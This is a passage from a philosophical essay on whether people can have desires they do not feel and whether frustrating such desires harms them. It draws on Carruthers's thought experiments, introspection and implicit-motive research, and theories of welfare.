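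Researchers can control the weights if they study artificial systems instead of people. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give particular weights to the features of options when making choices. The models then reported those weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement extended to some decisions that the models had not learned to make in this way. Researchers can choose weights that nobody would guess from general knowledge. An accurate report of such weights is evidence that the report depends on something in the model itself. The design doesn't show that the access is direct, because a model might work out its answer by imagining what it would choose in a few cases, which would be a kind of self-interpretation. It also doesn't require the models to have desires,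 since a weight can influence a choice, and a report can match that weight, even if the model has none.

The people in these experiments knew what they were choosing between and usually knew which option they preferred. Ruth has a wish to fail, but she doesn't know that failure is one of the things she is weighing. If someone asked her how much the salary and the working hours each mattered to her, she might answer correctly and still leave out the consideration that decided her choice.

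### Predicting satisfaction

People can also know what they want and be wrong about whether they will like having it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, mostly captioned pictures of cats. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and, to their surprise, could each choose one to take home.

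Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter telephoned at the end of the term, about 25 days later for most of them, and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a combined score with an average of zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

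Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say what is good about a funny poster than about a Monet. The women who gave reasons listed about twice as many points for the humorous posters as against them, and rated them accordingly. Weeks later they had stopped thinking about the reasons, and their usual taste had returned. The women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as this explanation predicts, but there were too few of them to be sure. Giving reasons also affected women more if they had taken few art classes, perhaps because they had less idea how to describe what they liked about a painting.

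These women reported accurately what they wanted. They mostly took posters they had just rated highly, and on the day those who had given reasons liked their choices at least as much as the others did. If asked, a woman who chose a cat poster would have said truthfully that she wanted it, but she was wrong to think she would go on wanting it.

That matters for the method Byrne and Roche recommend, which is to find out what one wants by asking whether it is desirable. A woman who did this after listing her reasons might correctly conclude that she wanted the cat, because the list had changed her desire along with her judgement, but she would have been misled about her future. Smithies's suggestion, to imagine having the thing and notice how one feels, does rather better. Wilson and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who concentrated on their feelings, without trying to explain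 them, did not change their attitudes in this way.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had compared students' judgments with those of experts, who are observers only in a loose sense. In one study, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. A second study compared 243 students' choices of college courses with expert opinion. But knowing about jam does not make someone an expert on what a particular student likes. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they measured the women's own satisfaction in the poster study.

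An observer might have predicted that satisfaction from what similar people wanted, without any insight into the individual. Knowing that 20 out of 21 students would take a painting, he might have warned a woman holding a picture of a cat that she was likely to regret it, but he would have given the same warning to a woman who truly loved cats. The experiment did not test such an observer. The women in it who chose without analysing their reasons seem to have known well enough what they would like.

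Those women could judge the posters by how the posters made them feel. Penelope can't use that method for a desire she doesn't feel. If Ruth's brother used it to judge how much their father's approval would mean to him, he might feel nothing and conclude that it would mean little.

### Friends, strangers and oneself

To test whether observers judge a person better than she judges herself, researchers need a measure of what she is like that doesn't depend on either judgement. Simine Vazire used behaviour in the laboratory in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). She studied personality traits rather than desires, but her study is one of the clearest comparisons of people with their observers, and it tested a theory about when each should be more accurate.

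Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people will judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, because they notice worries they never mention. Others should be better judges of traits that are flattering to have or humiliating to lack, such as intelligence, because people are not neutral about their own. For traits that are easy to see and not very sensitive, such as talkativeness, both should be about equally accurate.

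In the study, 165 participants rated themselves, and each was also rated by four friends and up to four people they had just met. The participants then took a series of tests from which Vazire measured their behaviour. The results fitted the model. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, and friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity. On traits related to extraversion, all three groups were about equally accurate.

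Jessie Sun and Vazire later studied daily life instead of laboratory behavior in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (2019). Participants reported how they had behaved over short periods, and observers listened to recordings of the same periods. People seemed to know when they were being outgoing or conscientious. They showed less insight into when they were being considerate or rude, as one would expect if people find it hard to admit to being unpleasant.

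Evidence that friends are less biased is more mixed. Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly combined many earlier studies in *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (2019) and found that, on average, people did not describe themselves much more favourably than people who knew them well described them. Strangers were more critical. People may flatter themselves less than psychologists had supposed, or their friends may flatter them just as much, since people choose friends who think well of them. We can't tell which from the averages alone, and Vazire's model requires only that people be less accurate about sensitive traits, not that they always err in their own favour.

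These findings are about traits, and extending them to desires is a reasonable guess. A person is a good judge of her own anxiety partly because she feels it. If she doesn't feel a desire, she loses that advantage, though she may keep others, such as remembering thoughts the desire prompted. Whether her friends judge the desire better than she does then depends on how much it shows in her behaviour and how much she would mind having it.

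### What Ruth knows and what her friends know

Ruth has her private thoughts, her mental images and her memories of what she did when nobody else was there. She has also been present for her whole life, and even friends who have known her for ten years have seen only part of it.

Ruth's friends have some evidence that she lacks. They can see her face fall when someone mentions the interview and hear her tone when she says she is looking forward to it. They may also notice the pattern in her failures sooner, because they don't have to explain each one as it happens. Ruth remembers that she was ill the week the first application was due and that the director really was unreasonable, while her friends, who have less information, remember only that it went wrong three years running.

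But friends are not neutral. A friend who is fond of Ruth may refuse to believe that she would sabotage herself, while a colleague who wants the same job, or someone who has just read a book about self-sabotage, may believe it too readily. Observers can also share the subject's mistakes. In Latané and Darley's experiments on why bystanders fail to help, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, participants wrongly denied that the presence of other people had held them back. People who only heard the experiments described made the same mistake, saying that the presence of others would make no difference. If most people think that nobody could want to fail, Ruth's friends will probably think so too.

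The evidence is against Carruthers's comparison for desires that people feel, and he did not apply it to them in 1999. Nobody is as well placed as Ruth to say whether she is longing for a drink. People do make mistakes about why they want things and whether they will enjoy them, and an observer may sometimes judge those questions as well as they do. But people make these mistakes about conscious desires, so the mistakes can't be what distinguishes non-conscious ones.

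Whether observers can judge a non-conscious desire better than the person who has it depends on the desire. If Ruth does want to fail, her friends are probably better judges of this than she is, because the desire shows in what she does and she would be ashamed of it. Her brother would not be ashamed of wanting their father's approval, and once someone pointed out the phone calls and the violin, he could judge the evidence about as well as his sister. Suppose a man's unfelt wish to leave the city never affects what he does in front of others, but keeps turning his thoughts to farms and railway timetables. He could work out what he wants long before his friends suspected anything.

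Penelope is most like the brother. She and the people around her can all see her rub her leg and hear her scream, and she has no reason to hide from herself that something in her wants the pain to stop. So Carruthers may well be right that she and an observer are equally able to tell whether she has the desire. He would be wrong to say the same of the man who keeps thinking about farms, who can tell better than observers can, or of Ruth, whose friends can tell better than she can.

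These are predictions, and agreement between Ruth and her friends wouldn't confirm them, since they could all be mistaken. Vazire could compare people's opinions of their own intelligence with their scores on a test. To do the same for a non-conscious desire, a psychologist would need a measure of it that didn't depend on what the subject or her friends say about her.

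## Do people fare worse when their goals clash with motives they do not report?

Some psychologists believe they already have such a measure. They show people pictures, ask them to make up stories, and count how often certain themes occur. David McClelland and John Atkinson began developing the method in the late 1940s because they doubted that people could say what drives them. It is meant to measure implicit motives, which are lasting dispositions to seek particular kinds of satisfaction. Most of the research concerns three of these motives. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, define the achievement motive as a capacity for getting pleasure from mastering challenging tasks, the affiliation motive as a capacity for getting it from close, friendly relationships, and the power motive as a capacity for getting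 it from having an impact on other people.

If the method works, researchers can find people whose goals do not satisfy a strong motive that they would not mention if asked. They can then see whether those people fare worse than others.

### Scoring a story

In a typical version of the test, people look at six pictures and have five minutes to write a story about each. One picture shows a ship's captain talking to another man, and another shows two women scientists in a laboratory. Suppose Ruth writes this about the scientists:

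The two women have shared this laboratory for years. Tonight the younger one is leaving for a better job abroad, and both are sad. They have almost finished an experiment that nobody has managed before. The older woman puts down her flask and suggests going out for supper.

A coder who has never met Ruth scores the story using a manual. The sadness at parting counts as an affiliation image, and so does the supper. An experiment that nobody has managed before is a unique accomplishment, so it counts as an achievement image. The "better job" would count as a power image if someone in the story cared about its prestige, but nobody does, so the coder leaves it out. Ruth's story has two affiliation images and one achievement image in 50 words, or 40 and 20 per 1,000 words. Her final scores would come from all six stories, because a single story might reflect only the picture, or a leaving party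 she went to the night before.

The manuals are based on experiments in which researchers aroused a motive in some people, for example by telling them that a task would test their ability, and left others in a relaxed mood. Themes that were more common in the first group's stories than in the second's went into the scoring system.

Ruth might also fill in a questionnaire asking whether she often volunteers for difficult tasks. She thinks of herself as ambitious, so she says she does. If her other stories are like this one, she will score high for achievement on the questionnaire, but her stories will be mostly about friendship.

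### How well does one score predict the other?

McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ* (1989) that we should expect results like Ruth's because people have two independent motivational systems. The implicit system is based on feeling, while the explicit one consists of the values, beliefs and goals that form a person's self-image. According to Kehr's (2004) summary of this research, implicit motives lead to spontaneous behaviour that people often enjoy, while the motives people attribute to themselves depend more on social expectations and often take the form of goals or duties. McClelland and his colleagues thought psychologists had been wrong to use the name "the achievement motive" for both an implicit and a self-attributed motive, since scores for the two did not correlate.

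Köllner and Schultheiss combined 167 correlations between story scores and self-reports from 56 samples, with 6,151 people in all. After they adjusted for measurement error, the average correlation was 0.13, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, which was not reliably different from zero.

These correlations are very weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 means that of 100 people whose questionnaires put them above average for a motive, about 54 would also be above average on the stories, compared with 50 by chance. Differences in one score account for 1.7 per cent of the variation in the other, or 0.5 per cent without the adjustments. People also don't seem to learn more about their motives with age, since the correlation was no higher in older samples.

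The true relationship may be even weaker. Older studies reported higher correlations, and this was the strongest pattern in the data. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires and published mainly the results that encouraged this. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* (2013) found no significant positive correlations between story scores and self-reports in American or German samples, and two significant negative ones.

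On the other hand, the two tests differ in form as well as in what they are meant to measure. People write the stories in response to particular scenes, whereas questionnaires usually ask about life in general. Some researchers therefore wrote questionnaires that matched the story coding more closely. One study found better agreement with this method, but others did not. Agreement may also depend on the person. Thrash and Elliot (2002) found that the two scores were correlated in people high in self-determination, who tend to feel that they choose what they do.

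A weak correlation shows that a questionnaire is a poor way to find out someone's story score, but not that the stories reveal anything about what the person wants. The scores could reflect imagination, or very little. The case for taking them seriously depends on whether they predict something else that matters, such as how people feel when their goals go well or badly.

### Students and their goals

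Brunstein, Grässmann and Schultheiss (1998), in *Personal Goals and Emotional Well-Being*, looked for this effect in two groups of German students. They called goals about achievement or power agentic, and goals about closeness to other people communal. They grouped motives in the same way and used each student's stories to work out which kind was stronger.

The first group in *Study Brunstein et al. (1998)* consisted of 98 students, according to the World Database of Happiness. They wrote stories about six pictures, reported their progress towards their goals and kept a diary of their moods. Two coders independently scored the stories for motives and agreed on 92 to 95 per cent of classifications, depending on the motive. Students with mainly agentic motives felt better when they were making good progress on agentic goals and worse when they were not. Among students with weak agentic motives,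 progress on those goals made little difference to mood.

The more agentic a student's motives were, the more her mood depended on agentic progress (regression coefficient for the interaction 0.31) and the less it depended on communal progress, meaning getting closer to other people (−0.21). Differences in gender, extraversion and neuroticism did not explain these results.

The other 127 students took part from early November to mid-February. They wrote stories, listed two agentic and two communal goals for the semester, and rated how committed they were to each goal and how attainable it was. Later they rated their progress. On four occasions they also reported how often in the past week they had felt, for example, cheerful, contented, gloomy or dejected. Students who were strongly committed to attainable goals that fitted their motives became happier over the semester. Strong commitment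 to goals that did not fit their motives predicted a decline in happiness.

When an agentic student failed to make progress on an agentic goal, she failed to get something she consciously wanted, so these results are not evidence about non-conscious desires. She had written the goal down and knew it was going badly, though her implicit motive may have made the failure hurt more. The students who committed themselves to goals that didn't fit their motives are closer to Carruthers's case. A student whose stories were all about friendship might spend the winter working for high marks, get them, and feel low without knowing why.

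### Stress and symptoms

Baumann, Kaschel and Kuhl (2005), in *Striving for Unwanted Goals*, measured the mismatch directly, but only for achievement. Participants took a variant of the picture test in which they invented a story for each of 15 pictures without writing it down, then answered questions about the main character. They also rated themselves on four statements about enjoying difficult tasks. The researchers put both scores on the same scale and used the absolute difference between them as the size of the mismatch.

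Sixty-two people aged 14 to 57 took these tests in return for counselling, and rated their well-being on 16 items. On a scale with an average of zero, those whose scores roughly matched averaged 0.32. The ten people who described themselves as much keener on achievement than their stories suggested averaged −0.69, and the thirteen with the opposite mismatch averaged −0.42. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

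Baumann and colleagues studied the causes of mismatches as well as their effects. They theorize that people under stress lose touch with their implicit motives if they are bad at managing their moods, and so take on goals that do not suit them. Among the 62 people who came for counselling, those who found it hard to get started on difficult tasks had larger mismatches if their lives were demanding. People who could motivate themselves showed no such difference.

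They then studied 42 patients with conditions that included skin diseases, depression and alcohol abuse. The patients reported complaints such as headaches, anxiety and poor sleep when they began treatment and again three months later. Patients with larger mismatches had more complaints at the end, even after Baumann and colleagues allowed for their complaints at the start. The standardised coefficient was 0.27, meaning that a mismatch one standard deviation larger went with a complaint score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The result was only just statistically significant.

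Finally, they ran an experiment in which 32 people took the picture test, spent four minutes vividly imagining either someone who accepted them or someone who threatened them, and then described their attitude to achievement. People who tend to brood on bad experiences had larger mismatches after imagining the threatening person than after imagining the accepting one. People with larger mismatches also had lower well-being at the end of the session (coefficient −0.48).

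The people with the two kinds of mismatch fared about equally badly. This matters for the philosophical argument because the mismatch score may not be measuring frustrated motives. Someone whose stories show a strong interest in achievement, but who says she doesn't care about it, may have a motive that she fails to recognise and rarely satisfies. Someone with the opposite mismatch works hard for things he doesn't enjoy, but he has hardly any achievement motive to frustrate. He may be neglecting some other motive, but Baumann and colleagues did not measure this.

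Baumann and Quirin (2006) addressed this question more directly by studying the frustration of needs. Among 53 people, this frustration partly accounted for the link between difficulty managing moods and psychosomatic symptoms.

### Later research

Researchers continue to report that people do better when their goals fit their motives, and have extended the idea to new groups. *Up for the challenge* (2024) links matching power motives to well-being among nurses. *Realization of affiliation goals, interpersonal identity development, and well-being* (2024) examines the affiliation motive in German and Zambian adolescents. *Personality systems interactions theory* (2024) proposes on theoretical grounds that mismatch may be a hidden source of stress for people with chronic pain.

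The paper on nurses also states that roughly half of all people have mismatched motives. This follows from the weak correlation between the two scores. If two scores are unrelated and we call each one high or low depending on whether it is above the median, half of all people will be high on one and low on the other. Many of them will be close to the median on both, so the figure doesn't show that half the population is living with a serious conflict.

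*Reclassifying congruence in wellbeing*, a recent systematic review, covers 130 studies of how well people's lives fit their motives, relationships and values. The research on motives was the most coherent and well developed. The best evidence came from studies that followed the same people over short periods, often with diaries. Participants tended to report more energy and better moods when their activities fitted what they wanted. But most of the studies measured fit and well-being at the same time, and few showed that better fit came before better mood. The review was about well-being over short periods, so little long-term research would be expected, but it found little evidence that effects lasted even from one measurement to the next.

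### Does the mismatch make people unhappy?

A mismatch and a low mood could go together because the mood causes the mismatch. A woman who has been miserable for weeks may write stories with fewer triumphs in them, or describe herself as less ambitious than usual. Something else, such as a bad job, could also cause both.

Brunstein and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring motives and commitment to goals at the start of the semester and mood at the end. Baumann and colleagues did the same with the patients. They also tested the alternative explanation that a mismatch makes people cope badly with stress, but the data did not support it. Neither group could assign people their goals, though, and students who choose goals that don't suit them may differ from other students in many ways that also affect their happiness.

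Chance determined who imagined a threatening person in the imagery experiment, so its design supports the claim that threat can widen the gap between what some people say about themselves and what their stories suggest. It can't show that the wider gap then made them unhappy, because imagining a threatening person is unpleasant, and that could have both lowered their mood and changed how they described themselves.

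To find out whether mismatch itself is harmful, researchers would have to assign people goals at random and compare those whose goals fitted their motives with those whose goals did not. Sheldon, Prentice and colleagues (2015), in *Matches between assigned goal-types and both implicit and explicit motive dispositions*, went some way towards this by assigning goals to people who would ordinarily have chosen their own. A match with either implicit or explicit motives predicted how far people pursued the goal out of interest and conviction. This makes it less likely that the effects of fit come only from differences between people who choose suitable goals and people who choose unsuitable ones. However, this finding concerns people's motivation rather than their happiness. Schultheiss (2021) reviews research on ways of bringing people's goals into line with their motives, and a trial that did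 this for some people and not others could test directly whether mismatch is harmful.

### Do the stories measure desires?

Story scores could be unstable even when coders agree closely, because two coders can agree perfectly about a story that its author would not have written the next day. Baumann and colleagues report that people who took their version of the test twice got fairly similar results, with a correlation of 0.72. Even much lower reliability would not explain why story scores don't match what people say about themselves. If reliability were only 0.4, correcting for it would raise the correlation that Köllner and Schultheiss found to about 0.17.

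Unreliable scores should also make it harder to predict anyone's mood, so the results about well-being support the stories as a measure. But the samples had only 32, 42 and 62 people, and several results were close to the threshold for significance, so some of what Baumann and colleagues found may be due to chance.

Even if the stories measure something lasting, it might not be a desire. A desire is directed at a particular outcome, which is why the man avoiding his brother changes his route whenever he learns where his brother is. An affiliation motive has no particular outcome as its object. It makes Ruth more likely to enjoy lunch with a friend, to notice when someone is left out and to be miserable in an office by herself. An affiliation score couldn't confirm her friends' suspicion that she wants to fail. At most, it would suggest why she might want to, if promotion would take her away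 from her team.

Smithies's theory fits implicit motives better than the functional account does. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it, then a capacity to enjoy friendship is at least close to a desire for friendship. But on that theory, the motive may be entirely conscious. Ruth feels the pleasure whenever she is with her friends, and she could probably feel it now by imagining an evening with them. She has missed how much this pleasure matters to her compared with the satisfactions of success. That is an important gap in her self-knowledge, but it is different from having a desire that involves no feeling.

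A person whose scores disagree doesn't necessarily have a motive that she is unaware of. Ruth may know that she loves company and still agree on a questionnaire that she often volunteers for difficult tasks, because both are true. People may also recognise a motive and prefer not to admit to it. Köllner and Schultheiss expected this for power, because wanting power can suggest aggression. The correlation for power was the lowest, though not by enough to rule out chance.

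### Unrecognised motives and felt harm

If the results about well-being hold up, they support part of what Carruthers claimed. Suppose Ruth wins her promotion and moves to an office on another floor. She sleeps badly and feels flat, and blames the workload. When a friend asks whether she misses the old team, she says truthfully that she hardly thinks about them. She adds that losing their company has done her no harm, but she could easily be wrong about that. She knows that she feels low but not why, and Nisbett and Wilson's research gives little reason to trust her explanation. A psychologist who had read her stories might make a better guess, but it would still be a guess, because effects of the size that Baumann and colleagues found leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

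Ruth is mistaken about the cause of something she feels, whereas Penelope may be mistaken about whether something can be bad for her when she feels nothing. None of these studies could detect that kind of harm, because the students reported their moods, the people who came for counselling rated their well-being, and the patients listed complaints they had noticed. Penelope would tick "cheerful" and "contented" on the same forms and report no distress from her unfelt desire. The researchers would record that she was doing well, whether or not the desire's frustration was bad for her.

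Adding a measure that didn't rely on feelings would help less than one might expect. Baumann and colleagues suggest that mismatch causes illness by raising the stress hormone cortisol, and a researcher could look for this effect in people who felt well. Finding it would show that an unsatisfied motive can damage someone's health before they notice anything wrong. But the damage would be bad for them because of the illness it led to, and it would be just as bad if noise or lack of sleep had caused it.

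## Is the frustration of a non-conscious desire itself a harm?

Carruthers claims that frustration can be bad for someone even if it never makes her ill or unhappy. He means harm at the time rather than lasting damage. If someone suffers intense pain and forgets it as soon as it stops, it was still bad for her while it lasted. If unfelt frustration can be bad in the same way, the pins may harm Penelope even though she feels nothing and her legs heal perfectly.

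Carruthers's argument starts with pain that people do feel. He thinks pain is bad because people want to be rid of it, and not, as most of us would say, because of how it feels. A patient who has a boil lanced puts up with the pain for the sake of the result, and would gladly do without it. A pure masochist, as Carruthers imagines him, welcomes certain pains for their own sake, and would not wish them away even if he could keep everything else about the occasion. Those pains feel just as they would to anyone else but do him no harm, so the feeling alone can't be what makes pain harmful. On this account, pain harms other people because they have a feeling they want not to have.

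Perhaps the harm consists of the feeling and the frustrated desire together. The masochist has only the feeling, so his case doesn't rule this out. Carruthers dismisses the suggestion in a footnote, arguing that frustration can harm people when no sensation is involved and that it is simplest to treat pain the same way. But if the suggestion is right, Penelope doesn't suffer this harm, because she has the frustrated desire without the feeling.

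### The woman on the rocket

A desire can be frustrated in two ways. Suppose Ruth's brother wants their father's approval, and their father praises him but privately thinks him a disappointment. The brother's desire is objectively frustrated, because he lacks what he wants. If instead their father approves of him but the brother believes otherwise, his desire is subjectively frustrated, because he believes he lacks what he wants.

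Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Joel Feinberg, think that objective frustration is enough for harm. If they are right, Penelope is harmed whatever she feels or believes, because something in her wants the pain to stop and it hasn't stopped.

Carruthers denies that the frustration of a desire is itself a harm, although he accepts that people usually want things to be a certain way and not merely to believe that they are. A man who wants his wife to be faithful would not be content with a convincing lie. But it doesn't follow that an affair he never discovers is bad for him. Carruthers ties harm to sympathy, so he asks whether a kind stranger would have anything to feel sorry for the man about. Carruthers thinks that if the man dies happy, the affair did him no harm. People who disagree may be thinking of the wrong his wife did, or of the risk that he would find out.

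To remove these distractions, Carruthers imagines a woman who has left Earth forever on a rocket with no radio. One of her deepest desires is for people on Earth to honour her late husband, and before leaving she paid for a statue of him. Months later, lightning destroys it. Nobody has wronged her, and she can never find out. Carruthers thinks the lightning has plainly not harmed her, and that a stranger who rebuilt the statue would be doing her no kindness. A friend might feel obliged to rebuild it, but only because friends take on each other's goals.

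A statue may seem too trivial to settle the matter, so he also imagines that the woman's children die in a fire after she has gone. He admits he feels sympathy if she left only to earn money for their schooling, but he thinks this is because her sacrifice was for nothing. If she instead left because she couldn't bear to live among the ungodly, he thinks the sympathy disappears, though other readers may still feel it.

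Carruthers warns that imagination has limits, and that warning is a reason to distrust his reaction. Anyone who imagines the rocket case from the woman's point of view will find nothing wrong, since she pictures her children safe at home. If failing to imagine distress is poor evidence that Penelope is unharmed, it is also poor evidence that the woman is unharmed.

In his later paper on suffering, Carruthers assumes that harm requires some effect on a creature's mental life. He notes that if this is wrong, there is one more reason to sympathise with creatures that lack consciousness, so the mistake would not damage his case for Penelope. The rocket example matters because it leads many people to think that harm must be felt. But the woman neither feels the loss of the statue nor knows about it, and either fact might explain why the lightning does her no harm.

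Carruthers thinks her ignorance explains it. Unlike a hungry animal, which is aware that it isn't eating, she never comes to believe that she lacks what she wants. By contrast, if Ruth gets her promotion while part of her still wants to fail, she knows that she hasn't failed. Her wish is then subjectively frustrated, even though she sincerely denies ever having had it. Penelope's case also requires something in her to register that the pain is continuing. She keeps rubbing her leg, which suggests that something does.

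### Phenumb's disappointments

To test whether the harm comes from feeling or belief, Carruthers invented Phenumb, a character who has the belief without the feeling. Phenumb talks, sees colours as vividly as anyone and feels pain when he stubs his toe. He lacks only the feelings that normally come with success and failure, perhaps because he can't perceive changes in his own adrenaline. Carruthers compares him to Mr Spock from *Star Trek*.

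Suppose Phenumb has spent six years restoring a boat, and it sinks on its first trip. He feels no pang, but he believes he has failed, still wishes the boat were afloat, and says he has lost something valuable to him. Carruthers thinks it is obviously appropriate to be sorry for him. If Phenumb asks for help raising the boat, a decent neighbour should feel somewhat inclined to help, even though she knows he won't feel any satisfaction if they succeed.

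An ordinary boat owner would be worse off than Phenumb, and Carruthers can explain why without treating the owner's misery as the basic harm. The owner has two frustrated desires, to get his boat back and not to feel miserable, while Phenumb has only the first.

Many people will share the reaction to Phenumb, but it isn't clear what prompts it. He has lost something he wanted, but he also judges that it was worth having and says so. Carruthers relies on such statements. Suppose instead that Phenumb sincerely said, after careful thought, that he had never cared about the boat, and that his six years of work were the only evidence that he had. A neighbour might be puzzled by him but would be less likely to feel sorry for him. This Phenumb would be much more like Penelope.

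### From Phenumb to Penelope

Carruthers sees only two differences between Phenumb and a creature whose desires are all non-conscious. Phenumb has beliefs about his desires, and he has preferences about which of them he satisfies. If neither explains why his loss is bad for him, it would have been just as bad had the desire been non-conscious.

He quickly dismisses the first difference, Phenumb's belief that he wants the boat. Phenumb's desire is frustrated because he does not get the boat. The belief is about his own mind, and it is hard to see how adding it could make a harmless frustration harmful.

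He dismisses the second with the example of Mary, the smoker who is trying to give up. If people are right to feel sorry for her because she can't have a cigarette, a frustrated desire can be bad for someone who doesn't want to satisfy it.

One weakness in this argument is that Mary feels her craving. Carruthers thinks he can ignore the feeling because Phenumb's case has shown that feeling isn't what makes frustration bad. But that case shows, at most, that frustration can be bad without an unpleasant feeling, not that unpleasant feelings never explain why a frustration is bad. Perhaps frustration harms someone if she either feels it or values what she is missing. Phenumb values his boat, and Mary feels her craving. Penelope does neither, so her frustration might not harm her even if Carruthers is right about Phenumb and Mary.

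Carruthers could reply that it is simpler to say frustration is always bad, no matter who suffers it or how. Simplicity counts for something, but a person who thinks Penelope is plainly unharmed has no reason to give up that judgement for a simpler theory. To persuade that person, Carruthers has to fall back on his point about the limits of imagination, which doesn't show that Penelope is harmed.

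The list of differences also depends on his old theory of consciousness. According to higher-order thought theory, Phenumb's desire is conscious because he can think about it directly, so once Phenumb's beliefs about his desires turn out not to matter, consciousness has nothing left to contribute. On the workspace theory that he now defends, Phenumb's desire also differs from Penelope's because its content is in working memory. This difference may not matter to Phenumb's welfare either, but the 1999 argument doesn't cover it.

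### Desires that move people and desires that attract them

Even philosophers who believe that welfare consists in getting what one wants rarely count every desire. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that is harmless and causes neither pleasure nor pain. An addict who injected it every morning would satisfy a strong desire each time, but he seems no better off for it.

L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood deal with such cases by counting only what people find attractive, not everything they are moved to do. As Mogensen explains, this also accounts for self-sacrifice. A guest who, out of politeness, leaves the last slice of pizza does what she is most motivated to do, but she still gives up something good for her, because she is attracted to the pizza and not to following etiquette.

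Whether this restriction excludes Penelope depends on what attraction is. Eden Lin suggests that it partly consists in feeling a certain way about the thing, in which case no unfelt desire can count. Mogensen takes the question to be whether affect can be unconscious, and argues that it can. He appeals to the drinking experiments and to Jesse Prinz's theory of emotion. According to Prinz, an emotion registers changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and so tracks dangers, losses and other things that matter to the creature. It seems that an emotion could do both without being conscious.

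Mogensen gives a parallel account of what is bad for people, on which a life goes worse when something happens that the person is averse to. Aversion is the opposite of attraction and involves negative affect. Penelope fits Mogensen's account rather well, because her pains make her scream and, on Carruthers's account, her pathway for aversion still works. If strong negative affect can ever be unfelt, hers is a plausible case.

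If Phenumb has no emotions at all about his boat, Mogensen should say that losing it is not bad for him, or at least not because it frustrates his desire. He says this about similar creatures imagined by David Chalmers, which are conscious and have serious goals but never feel happiness or suffering. He adds that it could still be wrong to kill them, because they might deserve respect even if nothing can benefit or harm them. He also points out that a creature may have emotions without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant. So if some part of Phenumb's brain registers the rush of adrenaline when the boat sinks, he may be upset without knowing it.

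That is awkward for Carruthers, who used Phenumb to make a case for creatures like Penelope. On Mogensen's view, Penelope may be the clearer case of harm, and Phenumb's ability to tell people what he values would not make up for a complete lack of emotion.

One can still reasonably ask why an unfelt emotion should matter to anyone's welfare. Mogensen grants that it is hard to believe the masked faces made the thirsty students' lives go any better or worse, but he thinks this may be because the students' reactions were so weak. As an example of a strong emotion, he uses Shelly Kagan's story about a planet of robots that make art, make friends and raise families but have no conscious experience. A scientist catches a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to let it go. Kagan thinks it would be wrong for the scientist to continue, because the robots are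 agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but gives a different reason. He thinks people are troubled by the mother's desperation. On Kagan's account, companies have preferences too, but breaking up a company doesn't trouble people in this way.

He does not rely much on the story, because readers who are told that the desperate mother has no feelings may be unable to avoid imagining them. So the limits of imagination may make people feel too much sympathy for the robot, just as Carruthers thinks they make people feel too little for Penelope.

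### Must people be aware of what they want?

Forrester argues for another restriction in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, that people benefit from getting what they want only if they are aware of getting it. He supports this with the example of an author in a repressive country who works for years on a book and gives the manuscript to a friend to smuggle out. The friend publishes it abroad, where readers admire it, but the author never hears of this. Forrester thinks the author gets no benefit from the book's success.

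So far this resembles what Carruthers says about the woman on the rocket, but Forrester adds that people must also be aware of the desire. He considers this a weak condition and includes it mainly for completeness, because people nearly always know what they want. He says an observer could conclude that someone wanted a thing without knowing it only after seeing her do something like trying to get it while asking herself whether she wanted it. Ruth and the man avoiding his brother behave in roughly that way, so the condition is not weak in their cases.

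Forrester discusses benefits, and harms may work differently. If his condition applies to harms too, Penelope is unharmed as long as she doesn't know that she wants the pain to stop. Now suppose a friend convinces her that her screaming and rubbing must mean she has this desire. She is then aware of it, at least in the sense that she consciously knows about it. The friend's explanation would therefore make the next pin harmful to her, although it does the same thing to her leg as the last one and she feels no more than she did before. A defender of the condition could avoid this result by requiring direct awareness, which Penelope will never have.

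Most of Forrester's arguments support only the first half of his requirement. For example, he points out that it would be foolish to accept a dollar to forget that all one's desires had come true. This suggests that it matters to people to know how things have turned out, but not that knowing about their own desires matters in the same way.

Forrester also describes a dog that wants its owner to be at home while she hides in the bathroom. Although she is home, the dog is no better off until it finds her. A dog presumably has no concept of desire, so it may seem unable to be aware of its own desires, but Forrester answers that awareness doesn't require concepts. A simpler description is that the dog wants its owner and then sees her, which Carruthers thinks is all an animal needs. If that is enough for a dog to benefit, it is unclear why Penelope must know about her desire before its frustration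 can harm her.

### Must a harm bother the person harmed?

Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for someone must be something he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint. Without it, a theory could imply that a man's life is excellent even though everything in it leaves him indifferent. If harms have to resonate too, nothing can be bad for Penelope unless it would bother her.

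Railton's awareness condition makes this hard to apply. If Penelope only has to know the facts, she might learn everything about her nerves and behaviour and still not mind. If she has to feel the pain, she would mind it, but she would be minding a felt pain, and hers is unfelt.

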